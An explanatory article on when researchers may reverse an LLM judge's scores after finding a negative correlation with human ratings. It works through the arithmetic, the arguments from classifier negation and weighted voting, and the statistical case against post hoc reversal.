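# Reversing an LLM judge's scores after comparing them with human ratings

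## What reversing a judge's scores does

An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to rate or compare text, usually the outputs of other language models. The prompt gives a criterion and a scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5, followed by the text, and the researcher takes a number or a label from the reply. People used to do all of this rating. Expert ratings are still the standard in fields like medicine, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Li, Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, 46 of them from the first two months of 2026 (*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, 2026).

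Some LLM judges reward fluent writing over accurate content, and some may overrate text from models of their own family. Researchers therefore often have people rate a sample of the same items and compare the two sets of scores. The sample tends to be small compared with the number of items the judge scores. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a judge scored 3,560 one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers, and people rated 60 of them. Any decision about the scale based on those 60 also applies to the other 3,500, which no person rated.

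An LLM judge's scores usually rise and fall with human ratings. In the 13 healthcare studies whose correlations Li and colleagues compare, every correlation is positive, from 0.40 to 0.94. Occasionally, though, the judge gives its lowest scores to the items that people rate highest. One option then is to reverse the judge's scores, so that the lowest become the highest.

### Correlation and agreement

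Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores move together. Pearson's r works on the values. With h for the human ratings and s for the judge's scores,

r = Σ(h − mean h)(s − mean s) ÷ √[Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(s − mean s)²]

Each product in the numerator is positive when the person and the judge both score an item above their own averages, or both below, and negative when one scores it above and the other below. The denominator only scales the result to between −1 and 1. Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks.

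Agreement, unlike correlation, measures how close the two sets of scores are in value. *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* gives the example of a heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats per minute too high, which correlates perfectly with an accurate monitor but never agrees with it. Researchers measure agreement with the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between judge and human scores, or Cohen's kappa, which is the rate of matching labels corrected for chance matches. The signed bias, which is the average of the judge's score minus the human's, shows whether the judge tends to score higher or lower than humans.

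Correlation and agreement differ widely in practice. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open-weight models rate 300 answers from 0 to 100. The models' scores correlated weakly with the human averages (r = 0.275 and 0.340) and were on average 23.0 and 9.5 points higher. Subtracting 23 points from every score of the higher-scoring model would remove its average bias without changing r. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested how well 54 judges rated the accuracy of answers to questions. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human consensus, but only 27 also passed a test of agreement based on kappa.

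A single r can overstate even how well a judge orders items. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond correlation* that when human raters disagree on many items, a judge can seem to match the human majority as well as people match each other. As the share of items with consistent human labels grows, the judge falls well behind.

### The arithmetic of reversal

Reversal, or flipping, replaces each score s with (L + H) − s, where L and H are the lowest and highest scores the scale allows. On a 1–5 scale that is 6 − s, so 5 becomes 1 and 3 stays 3. On a 0–1 scale it is 1 − s. L and H don't depend on which scores the judge gives, so on a 1–5 scale L is 1 even if the judge never scores below 4.

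Replacing every judge score s with c − s changes Pearson's r to exactly −r, whatever the constant c. The mean becomes c minus the old mean, so each score's deviation from the mean keeps its size but changes sign. Every product in the numerator of r therefore changes sign, while the denominator stays the same because it uses only squared deviations. Reversing the scores also reverses their ranks, so Spearman's ρ becomes −ρ.

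A researcher who computes a correlation of −0.9, reverses the scale and reports +0.9 has changed only its sign, so the second number is not a new finding. Reversal also does not change the spread of the scores or the judge's consistency when it rates the same item twice.

Reversing a judge's scores can change their agreement with the human ratings, and the outcome depends on where the scores fall on the scale. The table shows two invented judges, A and B, with five items each and the same human ratings.

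| | Human | Judge A | A reversed | Judge B | B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Item 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Item 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Correlation r | | −0.90 | +0.90 | −0.87 | +0.87 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Reversal looks most appealing for Judge A. The products in the numerator sum to −9 and each set of squares sums to 10, so r is −9/10. After reversal, three of the five scores match the human ratings exactly, the other two are off by one point, and the mean absolute error drops from 2.4 to 0.4.

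Judge B has nearly the same correlation (−3 ÷ √12, or −0.87), but reversal helps it much less. B gave every item a 4 or a 5. Reversal turns these scores into 2s and 1s, so B's average goes from 1.4 points above the human average of 3.0 to 1.4 points below it. The error falls from 1.8 to 1.4, but giving every item a 3 would produce an error of 1.2. A report that gave only the reversed correlation, r = +0.87, would not show these problems.

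Reversing a judge's scores reflects their mean across the midpoint of the scale. The reversed mean matches the human mean only if the judge's original mean and the human mean are equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides. Judge A meets this condition because both means are 3, which is the midpoint itself.

Most studies use a judge to compare systems, and reversing the scores also reverses the result of the comparison. Suppose a judge gives one system an average of 3.8 and another 3.2. Reversal changes the averages to 2.2 and 2.8, so the second system now leads by the same 0.6 points. With twenty systems, the whole ranking reverses. If one of the systems is the researcher's own, the choice of direction determines whether the paper reports an improvement or a failure.

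### Other choices that change the numbers

Reversal is one part of a scoring convention, the rule that turns a judge's raw output into reported numbers. The convention covers direction, scale, cut-offs and which scores enter a composite. It also covers details that are easy to overlook, such as how to treat replies that contain no readable score. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) follows an earlier practice of giving these replies the lowest score on the scale. That is a cautious default when low means bad, but reversing the finished scores gives every unreadable reply the highest score.

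Rescaling finished scores from 0–1 to 1–5 with a formula leaves r unchanged but can change the error considerably. Asking the judge to score on a different scale is a new measurement. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. On open-ended tasks, the scores were often not simple multiples of one another. Across all tasks, agreement with people was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10.

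A researcher can also fit a line that predicts the human ratings from the judge's scores. When r is negative, the line slopes downward, so the fit reverses the scale even if nobody chose to reverse it. For judge B, the best line turns a 5 into 1.5 and a 4 into 4.0, which puts the mean back at 3.0 and cuts the error to 0.6. The line corrects more than plain reversal does, but it takes two numbers from the human ratings (a slope and an intercept) while reversal takes only a sign, so a good fit on five items means very little.

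Reversing a judge's scores has a more abrupt effect when a cut-off turns them into passes and fails. If 4 or above is a pass, human raters pass two of the five items in the table, judge B passes all five, and reversed judge B passes none.

The remaining options are to drop a metric or to choose which metrics go into a composite. Han and colleagues did both in their interview study. They rescaled the judge's scores to the human 1–5 scale and averaged three of its five metrics. They left out the other two, Harmfulness and Stereotyping, because they were "negatively related to all human evaluation criteria". Their table has one exception, a correlation of +0.26 between Harmfulness and interpretive coherence, and each correlation was calculated from just five models. They could also have reversed the two metrics, since a high score on either means a worse response.

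On the published averages, the five models rank in the same order whether the two metrics are omitted, included raw or included reversed, because almost every response scored at the harmless end of the scale. But the choice does change the composite scores. The judge's top model gets 4.94 without the two metrics, 3.37 with them raw and 4.96 with them reversed. Human raters gave that model 3.94.

### Three grounds for the same formula

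A researcher can arrive at 6 − s for quite different reasons, and the formula keeps no trace of which one it was.

Whether a high score is good or bad may be declared beforehand. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes the prompts and score tables for the judges it offers. On its *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* page, the best answer for Helpfulness maps to 6, while "Yes" for Harmfulness maps to 1 and "No" to 0, so a high score is good for Helpfulness but bad for Harmfulness. Anyone combining the two into one composite can cite that page as the reason for reversing Harmfulness before any human ratings exist. Evaluation software can also record the direction. Under lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Metrics & Filters* guide, whoever writes a metric registers whether higher is better. A user can override that setting with one line in a configuration file, so the declaration is most useful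 when someone has kept a dated copy.

Questionnaire researchers have long reversed scores on reverse-keyed items, which are questions where a high answer means less of the quality being measured. The nursing study *Bridging the academic–clinical gap* reverse-scored three attitude items before analysis because the original questionnaire words them negatively.

Correcting a documented coding error is different, even if the error is discovered later. For example, a script might record "very helpful" as 1 when the rubric assigns it 5. A negative correlation with human ratings may well prompt the researcher to inspect the script, but the correction is justified by the mismatch between script and rubric, which anyone can check.

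Survey researchers use correlations to help find items that might need reverse coding. In *Pre-statistical harmonization of behavioral instruments across eight surveys and trials*, researchers carefully read the questions and response options, and also flagged an item as a candidate for reverse coding if it had a correlation below −0.2. In *Translation, cultural adaptation and pilot testing of a questionnaire*, on telemedicine for Greek cancer patients, a correlation analysis revealed reverse-worded items. The researchers recoded them where appropriate and disclosed the change.

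A researcher may also reverse the scale only because the reversed scores fit the human ratings better. For example, the prompt asks for 5 as the best score, the script reads a 5 as a 5, and nobody can find a mistake, but the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is still −0.87.

This reversal and the corrected error are both post hoc, meaning that the researcher decides after seeing results that the decision affects, so timing does not distinguish them. A better test is whether any reason for reversing would remain if the researcher had not seen the correlation. The published score table and the faulty script both provide such a reason. The last case has none, and a researcher who reverses whenever r is negative will report a positive correlation no matter how the judge scores.

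The dispute is about reversing scores on the basis of the correlation alone; the other two grounds for reversal are hardly controversial. Defenders hold that a judge that is reliably wrong about the order of items is as informative as one that is reliably right, so discarding its scores wastes good data. Some critics object that the direction of the scale becomes a researcher degree of freedom, a defensible choice that can produce a false result when the data guide it. Others question what the reversed score means, because if a judge of coherence has actually been rating, say, length, reversing its scores gives a measure of brevity. An intermediate view allows reversal if the researcher fixed the rule before seeing the result and checks the reversed scores against held-out human ratings. Which view fits a particular study depends mostly on why the correlation is negative and whether it would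 stay negative on new data.

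## The case for reversing: a judge that is consistently wrong is informative

Reversing a set of scores loses no information, because reversing them again restores the originals. A researcher can predict anything from the reversed scores that they could predict from the original ones. Defenders of reversal therefore care more about the size of a correlation than its sign.

A judge whose scores correlate with human ratings at r = −0.8 can predict those ratings as accurately as a judge at +0.8. The best straight-line prediction from a judge's scores leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance in the human ratings unexplained. Squaring removes the sign, so both judges leave 0.36 of the variance unexplained. Their typical prediction error is √0.36, or 0.6, times the standard deviation of the human ratings (roughly, the ratings' usual distance from their average). A judge at +0.3 leaves 0.91 of the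 variance unexplained and has a typical error of 0.95 standard deviations, which is hardly better than guessing the average every time. A researcher who looked only at the sign would keep the +0.3 judge and drop the −0.8 judge, which is far more informative.

The same holds for picking the better of two items. If the judge's scores and the human ratings are jointly normal (the two-variable version of a bell curve), a judge with correlation r orders a random pair the way people do with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This probability is about 80% at +0.8, 60% at +0.3 and 20% at −0.8. Always picking the item that the −0.8 judge scored lower therefore matches people about 80% of the time.

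A judge with a correlation near zero is a different case. Reversal turns −0.05 into +0.05, and neither is any use.

### Negating a classifier

Machine-learning researchers make the same argument about classifiers, and an LLM judge that passes or fails answers is a classifier with two classes. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot shows the judge as a point, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the share of bad answers that it passes (1 − specificity) on the horizontal. A judge that passes answers at random passes the same share of good and bad ones, so it lies on the diagonal. Judges above the diagonal do better than chance, and judges below it do worse.

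If a judge passes 20% of good answers and 70% of bad ones, swapping every verdict produces a judge that passes 80% of the good answers and 30% of the bad. On the plot, this reflects the point (0.7, 0.2) through the center to (0.3, 0.8). Swapping verdicts reflects every point this way, so any classifier below the diagonal moves above it when reversed.

In crowdsourcing, researchers pay many strangers to label items, and some of them click at random. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, measure how informative each annotator is with (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which has this symmetry built in. The measure is 0 for someone who labels at random and 1 for someone who is always right or, because of the square, always wrong. The judge in the example gets (0.2 + 0.3 − 1)² = 0.25, both before and after negation.

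In a simulation with 500 items, Raykar and Yu ranked ten good annotators, ten who labeled at random and ten who tended to flip the labels. The good annotators and the flippers were thoroughly mixed in the top twenty places, with a flipper in third, and the random annotators took the last ten.

A judge can have low accuracy and still be above the diagonal, because accuracy also depends on how many of the items are good. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are good, and a strict judge passes 36 of the good ones and one of the 10 bad ones. It is right only 45% of the time, but it passes 40% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. Reversing its verdicts would raise its accuracy to 55% but make it pass bad answers at a higher rate than good ones.

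The argument also applies to ratings on a 1–5 scale. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that the judge scores a random good item above a random bad one, counting ties as half. Reversing the scores turns an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8. Raykar and Yu's measure for such ratings, (2 × AUC − 1)², is 0.36 for both.

In *Repairing concavities in ROC curves*, Flach and Wu reverse only part of a classifier's scores. Where the curve falls below the straight line between two better points, they treat the corresponding interval of scores as unreliable and a candidate for inversion. For example, a judge might separate bad answers from decent ones well but score the decent ones above the excellent ones. Reversing only the top of its scale would preserve its separation of bad answers from decent ones. The drawback is that the researcher has to use the data to choose the interval as well as the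 direction.

### The weight of a rater who is usually wrong

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for combining several raters' answers to the same yes-or-no question. They assume that the raters err independently, that yes and no are equally likely to be right beforehand, and that the group knows each rater's accuracy p. The best rule is then a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of being right. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) also proves this formula for combining experts' predictions.

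The weight follows from Bayes' rule. A yes from a rater with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the truth is yes as when it is no. For independent raters these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A no counts with the opposite sign, and the group should answer yes when the total is above zero. With natural logarithms, three raters come out like this:

| Accuracy p | Weight | Chance that the truth is yes, after this rater alone answers yes |
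|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +2.20 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 20% |

The rater to ignore is the one who is right 50% of the time. A rater who is right 20% of the time has the same weight as one who is right 80% of the time, but with a minus sign, so a yes from one counts as a no from the other. Romaniega Sancho (2021) points out in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that giving a person's vote a negative weight is equivalent to reversing it.

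Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 20% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right only 33% of the time. Dropping the two bad raters raises accuracy to 90%, and reversing them instead raises it to 93%. This small gain is possible because the reversed raters' combined weight of 2.77 exceeds the good rater's 2.20, so they overrule the good rater when both disagree with it. Reversing a single rater with 20% accuracy would add nothing, because its weight of 1.39 is too small to overrule the good rater.

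Romaniega Sancho nevertheless avoids negative weights and gives every voter a weight of at least 1, so that nobody formally loses their vote. That rule is sensible for elections, but the concern does not apply to LLM judges, which have no right to a vote.

The formula's assumptions are a bigger obstacle. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, examine what happens when the group has to estimate p from a track record. A rater who gets all of five test questions wrong has an estimated p of 0 and a weight of minus infinity, so their reversed vote would overrule everyone else's. For short records, they instead use the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight, which is still negative for a rater who is usually wrong but never goes below −0.5. They also point out that no rule is best for every set of accuracies once the group has to estimate them.

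The other assumption is independence, and Shapley and Grofman give an example of what can go wrong without it. One of three voters is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with the same fairly high probability. If that probability is 80%, a voter picked at random is right 53% of the time, so all three weights are positive. But a unanimous vote is always wrong, because it includes the voter who is certain to be wrong. The group is right 64% of the time if it always follows the majority, and 68% if it follows 2–1 majorities but reverses unanimous votes. Several LLM judges built on the same model may well share errors, and then a fixed weight for each judge, positive or negative, may not be the best rule.

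With a single judge, the formula doesn't need the independence assumption. It reduces to following the judge if p is above one half and reversing it if p is below.

### Reversals that researchers plan in advance

Researchers routinely reverse scores when they have settled the direction before collecting any data. In questionnaire research, the scoring key specifies which questions to reverse. R Documentation's *scoreItems* page describes a function that takes a key with one entry per question: 1 to score it as it stands, −1 to reverse it and 0 to leave it out. In the worked example, 7 of 25 personality questions have a minus sign. A statement like "I don't care how other people feel" would get a minus sign on a scale of agreeableness. Because the sign depends on the wording of the question, a researcher can write the whole key before anyone has answered.

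Unless the user enters the lowest and highest possible answers, this function takes them from the data, which could give wrong results for an LLM judge that uses only part of the scale. Judge B in the earlier table, for example, gave only 4s and 5s on a 1–5 scale. The function would subtract those scores from 9 instead of 6, so the reversed scores would still be 4s and 5s. The correlation would be the same either way, so it would not reveal the mistake.

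Some machine translation metrics measure error, so a higher score means a worse translation. Translation edit rate (TER), for example, is based on the number of edits needed to turn a system's output into a human reference translation, as Mathur, Wei and colleagues (2020) explain in *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*. BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with the reference, so a higher score means a better translation. If both metrics work, TER correlates negatively with human ratings of quality and BLEU correlates positively.

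WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, compares such metrics every year. Four of the eleven baselines in Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, were error metrics of this kind. In 2018, the organizers of WMT's *metrics task* announced that they would use the absolute Pearson correlation when comparing whole translation systems, so that −0.9 for TER would count the same as +0.9 for BLEU. They kept the rule in their 2019 and 2020 announcements.

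The expected sign also depends on what the human raters record. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) compares metrics with the number of errors that human annotators marked. For one category of error in German-to-English translations, TER correlated with the error count at +0.36 and BERTScore, a similarity metric, at −0.54. A working quality metric should correlate negatively with error counts, and we can know this without looking at the data.

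Taking the absolute value of every correlation is cruder than necessary, because a researcher who knows that TER counts edits can reverse TER and leave the other metrics alone. A defender of post hoc reversal could fairly cite the absolute-value rule as a precedent, but it is not a reassuring one, because it can hide a metric's failure. If a metric like BLEU ranked the systems roughly backwards, with a correlation of −0.5, the table would show 0.5.

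More recent WMT instructions use a scale on which a higher score always means a better translation. For one of its two human scoring methods, WMT (2025) subtracts points from zero for each error, usually 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a passage with six major errors gets −30.

### Asking the judge for the worse answer

Goal-Reversed Prompting is a planned reversal for LLM judges. In *GRP*, Song, Zheng and Luo (2025) showed judges two answers to a question and asked which was worse instead of which was better. The inversion was part of the instructions, which gave each verdict a fixed label with the better answer first. A judge that found assistant A worse had to write "B>A".

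Song and colleagues tested this on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. GPT-4o wrote the answers in 350 pairs (154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in another 270. The full prompt told the judge to write its own answer first and compare both answers with it, while a short prompt asked for little more than a verdict. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as correct only if the judge got it right both times. Ties counted as wrong. A judge that picked answers at random would therefore score about 25%.

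The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly, first when the prompt was to pick the better answer and then when it was to pick the worse one.

| Judge | GPT-4o's answers, full prompt | Claude's answers, full prompt | GPT-4o's answers, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.71 → 66.23 | 52.22 → 52.96 | 47.14 → 51.43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.14 → 59.43 | 52.57 → 58.57 | 47.78 → 52.57 |
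| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00 → 66.00 | 42.22 → 44.07 | 48.57 → 53.14 |

Asking for the worse answer did better in all nine comparisons. The largest gain in any one subject was Claude's in math, from 60.71% to 76.79%, or nine more pairs out of 56. But GPT-4o got slightly worse at math, and Gemini at knowledge questions. Song and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the smallest gain in the table, 0.74 points, is just two pairs. Gemini's six-point gain on Claude's answers is also doubtful because neither 52.57% nor 58.57% matches a whole number of pairs out of 270, though both match one out of 350. All three judges date from 2024, so the gains may not carry over to current models.

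Reversal by itself cannot have produced these gains, because a judge that reached the same conclusions under both prompts would give the same labels and get the same score. The judges did better because the new question changed some of their conclusions. Goal-Reversed Prompting is therefore a new measurement, like asking for scores on a different scale. For reversing scores after comparing them with human ratings, the study shows only that an inverted question can give usable verdicts when the prompt specifies what each reply means.

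A low percentage under the strict scoring does not always mean that reversing the judge would help. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, got only 16% on GPT-4o's answers with the ordinary prompt, but reversing all its verdicts would not produce 84%. If a judge picks a different answer when the two answers swap positions, one of its two verdicts is wrong whether or not they are reversed. Only the pairs it got wrong both times would become correct.

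### What the argument assumes

Reversal is justified only if the researcher knows the sign, the sign stays the same on new items, and the judge responds to the construct, the quality the score is meant to measure. In a planned reversal, the researcher knows the sign in advance from the wording of a question, the definition of TER or the text of a prompt. In a post hoc reversal, the researcher has to infer it from the correlation.

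*Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (2017) tests a method that assumes the workers labeling the items are, on the whole, right more often than wrong. In a simulation where most workers were worse than chance, the method got 96.7% of the labels wrong, while the best achievable error was 3.1%. Reversing every label would have cut the error to 3.3%, so the labels contained almost all the available information, but in reverse. When skills were spread evenly between very good and very bad, the error averaged 60%, give or take 49 points over ten runs, so the method must have been almost entirely right in some runs and almost entirely wrong in others.

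Raykar and Yu mention algorithms that automatically flip malicious annotators' labels, but these start from the majority's labels, so they too rely on the crowd to determine which labels are reversed. A researcher with human ratings is in a better position, because those ratings come from outside the judge and can show whether its scores are reversed.

Defenders can also argue that reversal helps even when the sign of the correlation is uncertain. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a judge's correlation with human ratings will stay at −0.8 on new items, and thinks the alternative is +0.8. The reversed judge will then order a random pair correctly 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the time on average, against 50% for a coin flip. By this measure, reversing the judge is better than dropping it whenever the sign is more likely to hold than not. But the 74% is an average of two possible outcomes,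 since in any one study the reversed judge orders either about 80% or about 20% of pairs correctly. The calculation also leaves out how many human ratings the researcher would need to be 90% sure.

A planned reversal is also stable, because the wording of a question does not change from one sample to the next and TER counts edits whatever the text. But a correlation depends on the items used to calculate it. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) warns that a translation metric's correlation with human scores is "highly dependent on the underlying systems used". Possible reasons, according to Ma and colleagues, are that even people struggle to rank systems that are close in quality, and that different types of system make different errors, which some metrics detect better than others. Neither paper is about correlations that change sign, but a correlation that varies this much between sets of systems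 could cross zero.

Reversal works best on an annotator who knows the right label and gives the opposite one, like Raykar and Yu's malicious annotator, because it recovers exactly what the annotator knew. An LLM judge of coherence could be in a similar position if, for instance, it treats 1 as the best score. But it could also be scoring some other quality that happened to be negatively correlated with coherence in the sample, and its correlation with human ratings would be −0.8 in both cases.

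## The case against letting the correlation choose the direction

Researchers compare an LLM judge with human ratings to find out whether they can trust its scores, so the comparison has to be able to show that a judge is bad. A negative correlation is the clearest sign of a bad judge, and researchers who reverse the scale whenever r is negative will never report one. Readers who see r = +0.25 will assume that it could have been −0.25, but the researchers would have reported that result as +0.25 too.

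Reversing a judge's scores whenever they correlate negatively with human ratings improves the reported correlation even for judges that measure nothing, and the smaller the human sample, the bigger the improvement. This objection holds even when a particular reversal is correct. A judge that correlates at −0.8 with several hundred human ratings, for example, almost certainly does put those items in roughly the reverse order.

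### Researcher degrees of freedom

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Psychologists seldom settle all of these beforehand. They commonly tried several analyses and reported one that reached statistical significance, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Trying several analyses raises the chance of at least one false positive above 5%.

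To show how far this can go, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment and analyzed it with a standard statistical method. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that those who heard the Beatles were younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard the instrumental (20.1 years against 21.5, p = 0.040).

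They then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and 20 people in each group. A researcher who could choose between two correlated outcomes, or average them, got a false positive 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. The rate was 7.7% with the option of adding ten people per group after a nonsignificant first test, 11.7% with the option of controlling for gender, and 12.6% with the option of dropping one of three conditions. With all four options, the rate was 60.7%.

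Researchers can do all of this without bad intent. Simmons and colleagues blame a combination of ambiguity about the best decision and the wish for a significant result. Across about 30 articles, they found cut-offs for "too fast" reaction times that ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. None is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *False-Positive Citations*, recall that people used to think such practices were wrong the way jaywalking is wrong, until simulations showed that bank robbery was the better comparison.

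Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem can arise even when the researcher runs only one test. They write T(y; φ) for a test T on data y, where φ stands for the details of the analysis, such as exclusions, codings and the choice of comparison. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, a 5% test has a 5% false-positive rate. But φ often depends on the data, so the researcher is computing T(y; φ(y)). The test is sensible, but other data would have led the researcher to a different test that seemed just as sensible. Those other tests count too, because a false-positive rate is an average over all the data that could have turned up.

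One of Gelman and Loken's examples closely resembles reversing a judge's scores. In an experiment on extrasensory perception that Bem published in 2011, students guessed where an erotic picture would appear on a screen and were right 53.1% of the time. Critics suspected that Bem had searched for significant results, and Bem and colleagues replied that they had taken the hypothesis from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept that the hypothesis came first, but they point out that it would also have fitted a score significantly below chance, because arousal could have interfered with the students' precognition.

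With an LLM judge, φ is the direction of the scale. Suppose a judge's coherence scores have a correlation of −0.35 with 40 human ratings. The researcher rereads the prompt, notices that the model could have used 1 as the best score, reverses the scores and reports +0.35. They have computed only one correlation, and they believe their explanation. But they would have had no reason to reread the prompt if the correlation had been +0.35 originally.

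The same uneven scrutiny is a minor problem even when the corrections fix real coding errors. A researcher who inspects the script only after a negative result will find errors that lowered the judge's measured agreement with human ratings but miss those that raised it. Each correction is still right, but the remaining errors will tend to overstate that agreement.

### The cost of choosing one sign

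Suppose a judge's scores have no true correlation with human ratings. Across samples of n rated items, the sample correlation r will still vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), and its distribution will be close to a bell curve. If the researcher fixes the direction in advance, positive and negative values cancel out and the average r is zero.

A researcher who picks the better sign reports |r| instead of r. The average absolute value of a bell curve centered on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so the average reported correlation is about 0.8/√(n − 1). The table compares this average with the values of r needed for significance at the 5% level.

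| Human ratings (n) | Average r after choosing the sign | r needed, one-sided test | r needed, two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.11 would impress nobody, but these averages are larger in very small samples. With five data points, as in the interview study's correlations, a meaningless metric has an average correlation of about 0.4 after someone chooses its sign.

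The effect on significance tests is more serious. A researcher who expects a judge to agree with people might use a one-sided test, which counts only positive correlations as successes. With 50 ratings, an uninformative judge's correlation is above +0.24 in 5% of samples and below −0.24 in another 5%. Reversing the negative correlations makes the second group count as successes too, which raises the false positive rate from 5% to 10%. Simmons and colleagues found a similar increase when they simulated researchers choosing between two outcome measures.

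A larger sample doesn't lower the 10% false-positive rate. With 1,000 human ratings, an uninformative judge's correlation averages only 0.03 after the sign is chosen, but the significance threshold also falls, to 0.05, so the judge still passes one time in ten.

Many judges rate several criteria, which makes at least one false positive more likely. If five criteria are uninformative and independent, the chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the researcher may reverse any of them, each has a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes rises to 1 − 0.90⁵, or 41%. Both figures would be lower if the criteria were positively correlated, as they may well be when one judge rates them all in a single reply. If all five were identical, the figures would be 5% and 10%.

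A cautious researcher might reverse the scale only when the correlation is clearly negative, say below −0.2. With 50 ratings, this reduces the average correlation of an uninformative judge from 0.11 to 0.04. The false-positive rate stays at 10%, though, because any correlation that would be significant after reversal is below −0.24, so the scale is still reversed. With 100 ratings, the rule lowers the false-positive rate to about 7%, because an uninformative judge's correlation falls below −0.2 in only about 2% of samples.

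### Adding up criteria that each point the right way

The spurious correlation grows quickly when a researcher chooses a direction for each of several criteria and then averages them. Suppose a judge rates 30 answers on ten criteria, all of them pure noise, and the researcher reverses every criterion that correlates negatively with the human ratings. Each criterion then has an average correlation of m = 0.8/√29, or 0.148, with those ratings, which is too weak to take seriously.

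The composite does much better. Put every criterion and the human ratings on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let k be the number of criteria. The covariance between the sum of the criteria and the human ratings is then about k·m, because each criterion contributes m. The variance of the sum is k, one for each criterion, plus a small extra amount. Since the researcher has turned all the criteria toward the same human ratings, any two of them now correlate slightly with each other, by m² on average, and there are k(k − 1) such terms. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

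r ≈ k·m ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)m²)

With ten criteria, the expected correlation is 1.48 ÷ √11.97, or about 0.43. With 50 it is about 0.73, and it approaches 1 as the number of criteria grows. On new items, the expected correlation is zero however many criteria there are.

The lowest correlation in the 13 healthcare studies mentioned earlier was 0.40. A reader would accept a correlation of 0.43 as coming from a fairly weak but working judge, but here the researcher got it from ten random number generators by choosing a sign for each. This result is not evidence against those studies.

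Psychologists identified this problem long before there were language models. In his 1950 paper "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney", Edward Cureton asked what to make of a test's validity when it is measured on the same data used to pick the test's items, according to a summary by Hal Pashler that Gelman (2009) quotes in *A longstanding principle in statistics*. Cureton called the resulting estimates of predictive power "Baloney", as Vul and Pashler (2012) report in *Voodoo and circularity errors*. Choosing whether an item counts for or against a person is the same kind of decision as choosing whether to include it. On a key of 1, −1 and 0, like the one for personality questions, excluding an item sets its value to 0, and reversing it switches its value between 1 and −1.

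Vul and Pashler encountered the problem in brain imaging. In 2005, a visiting speaker told their department that activity in one small brain region explained most of the variation in how fast people walked out of the experiment several hours later. Vul and Pashler later surveyed studies that correlated brain activity with social behavior, and found that over half of the reported correlations came from regions that the researchers had picked because the correlation there was high.

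They explain that a measured correlation includes noise, which can raise or lower it. A region is more likely to pass the researcher's threshold when noise has raised its correlation, so the correlations that pass look stronger than they are, by an unknown amount. A stricter threshold produces fewer false findings but exaggerates the remaining ones more.

That last effect also applies to judges. Among uninformative judges with 50 human ratings each and a free choice of sign, those that pass the one-sided test have an average correlation of about 0.29. Fewer pass the two-sided test, but their average correlation is about 0.33. A stricter test reduces false positives, but a researcher still can't use the same ratings to estimate the size of the correlation.

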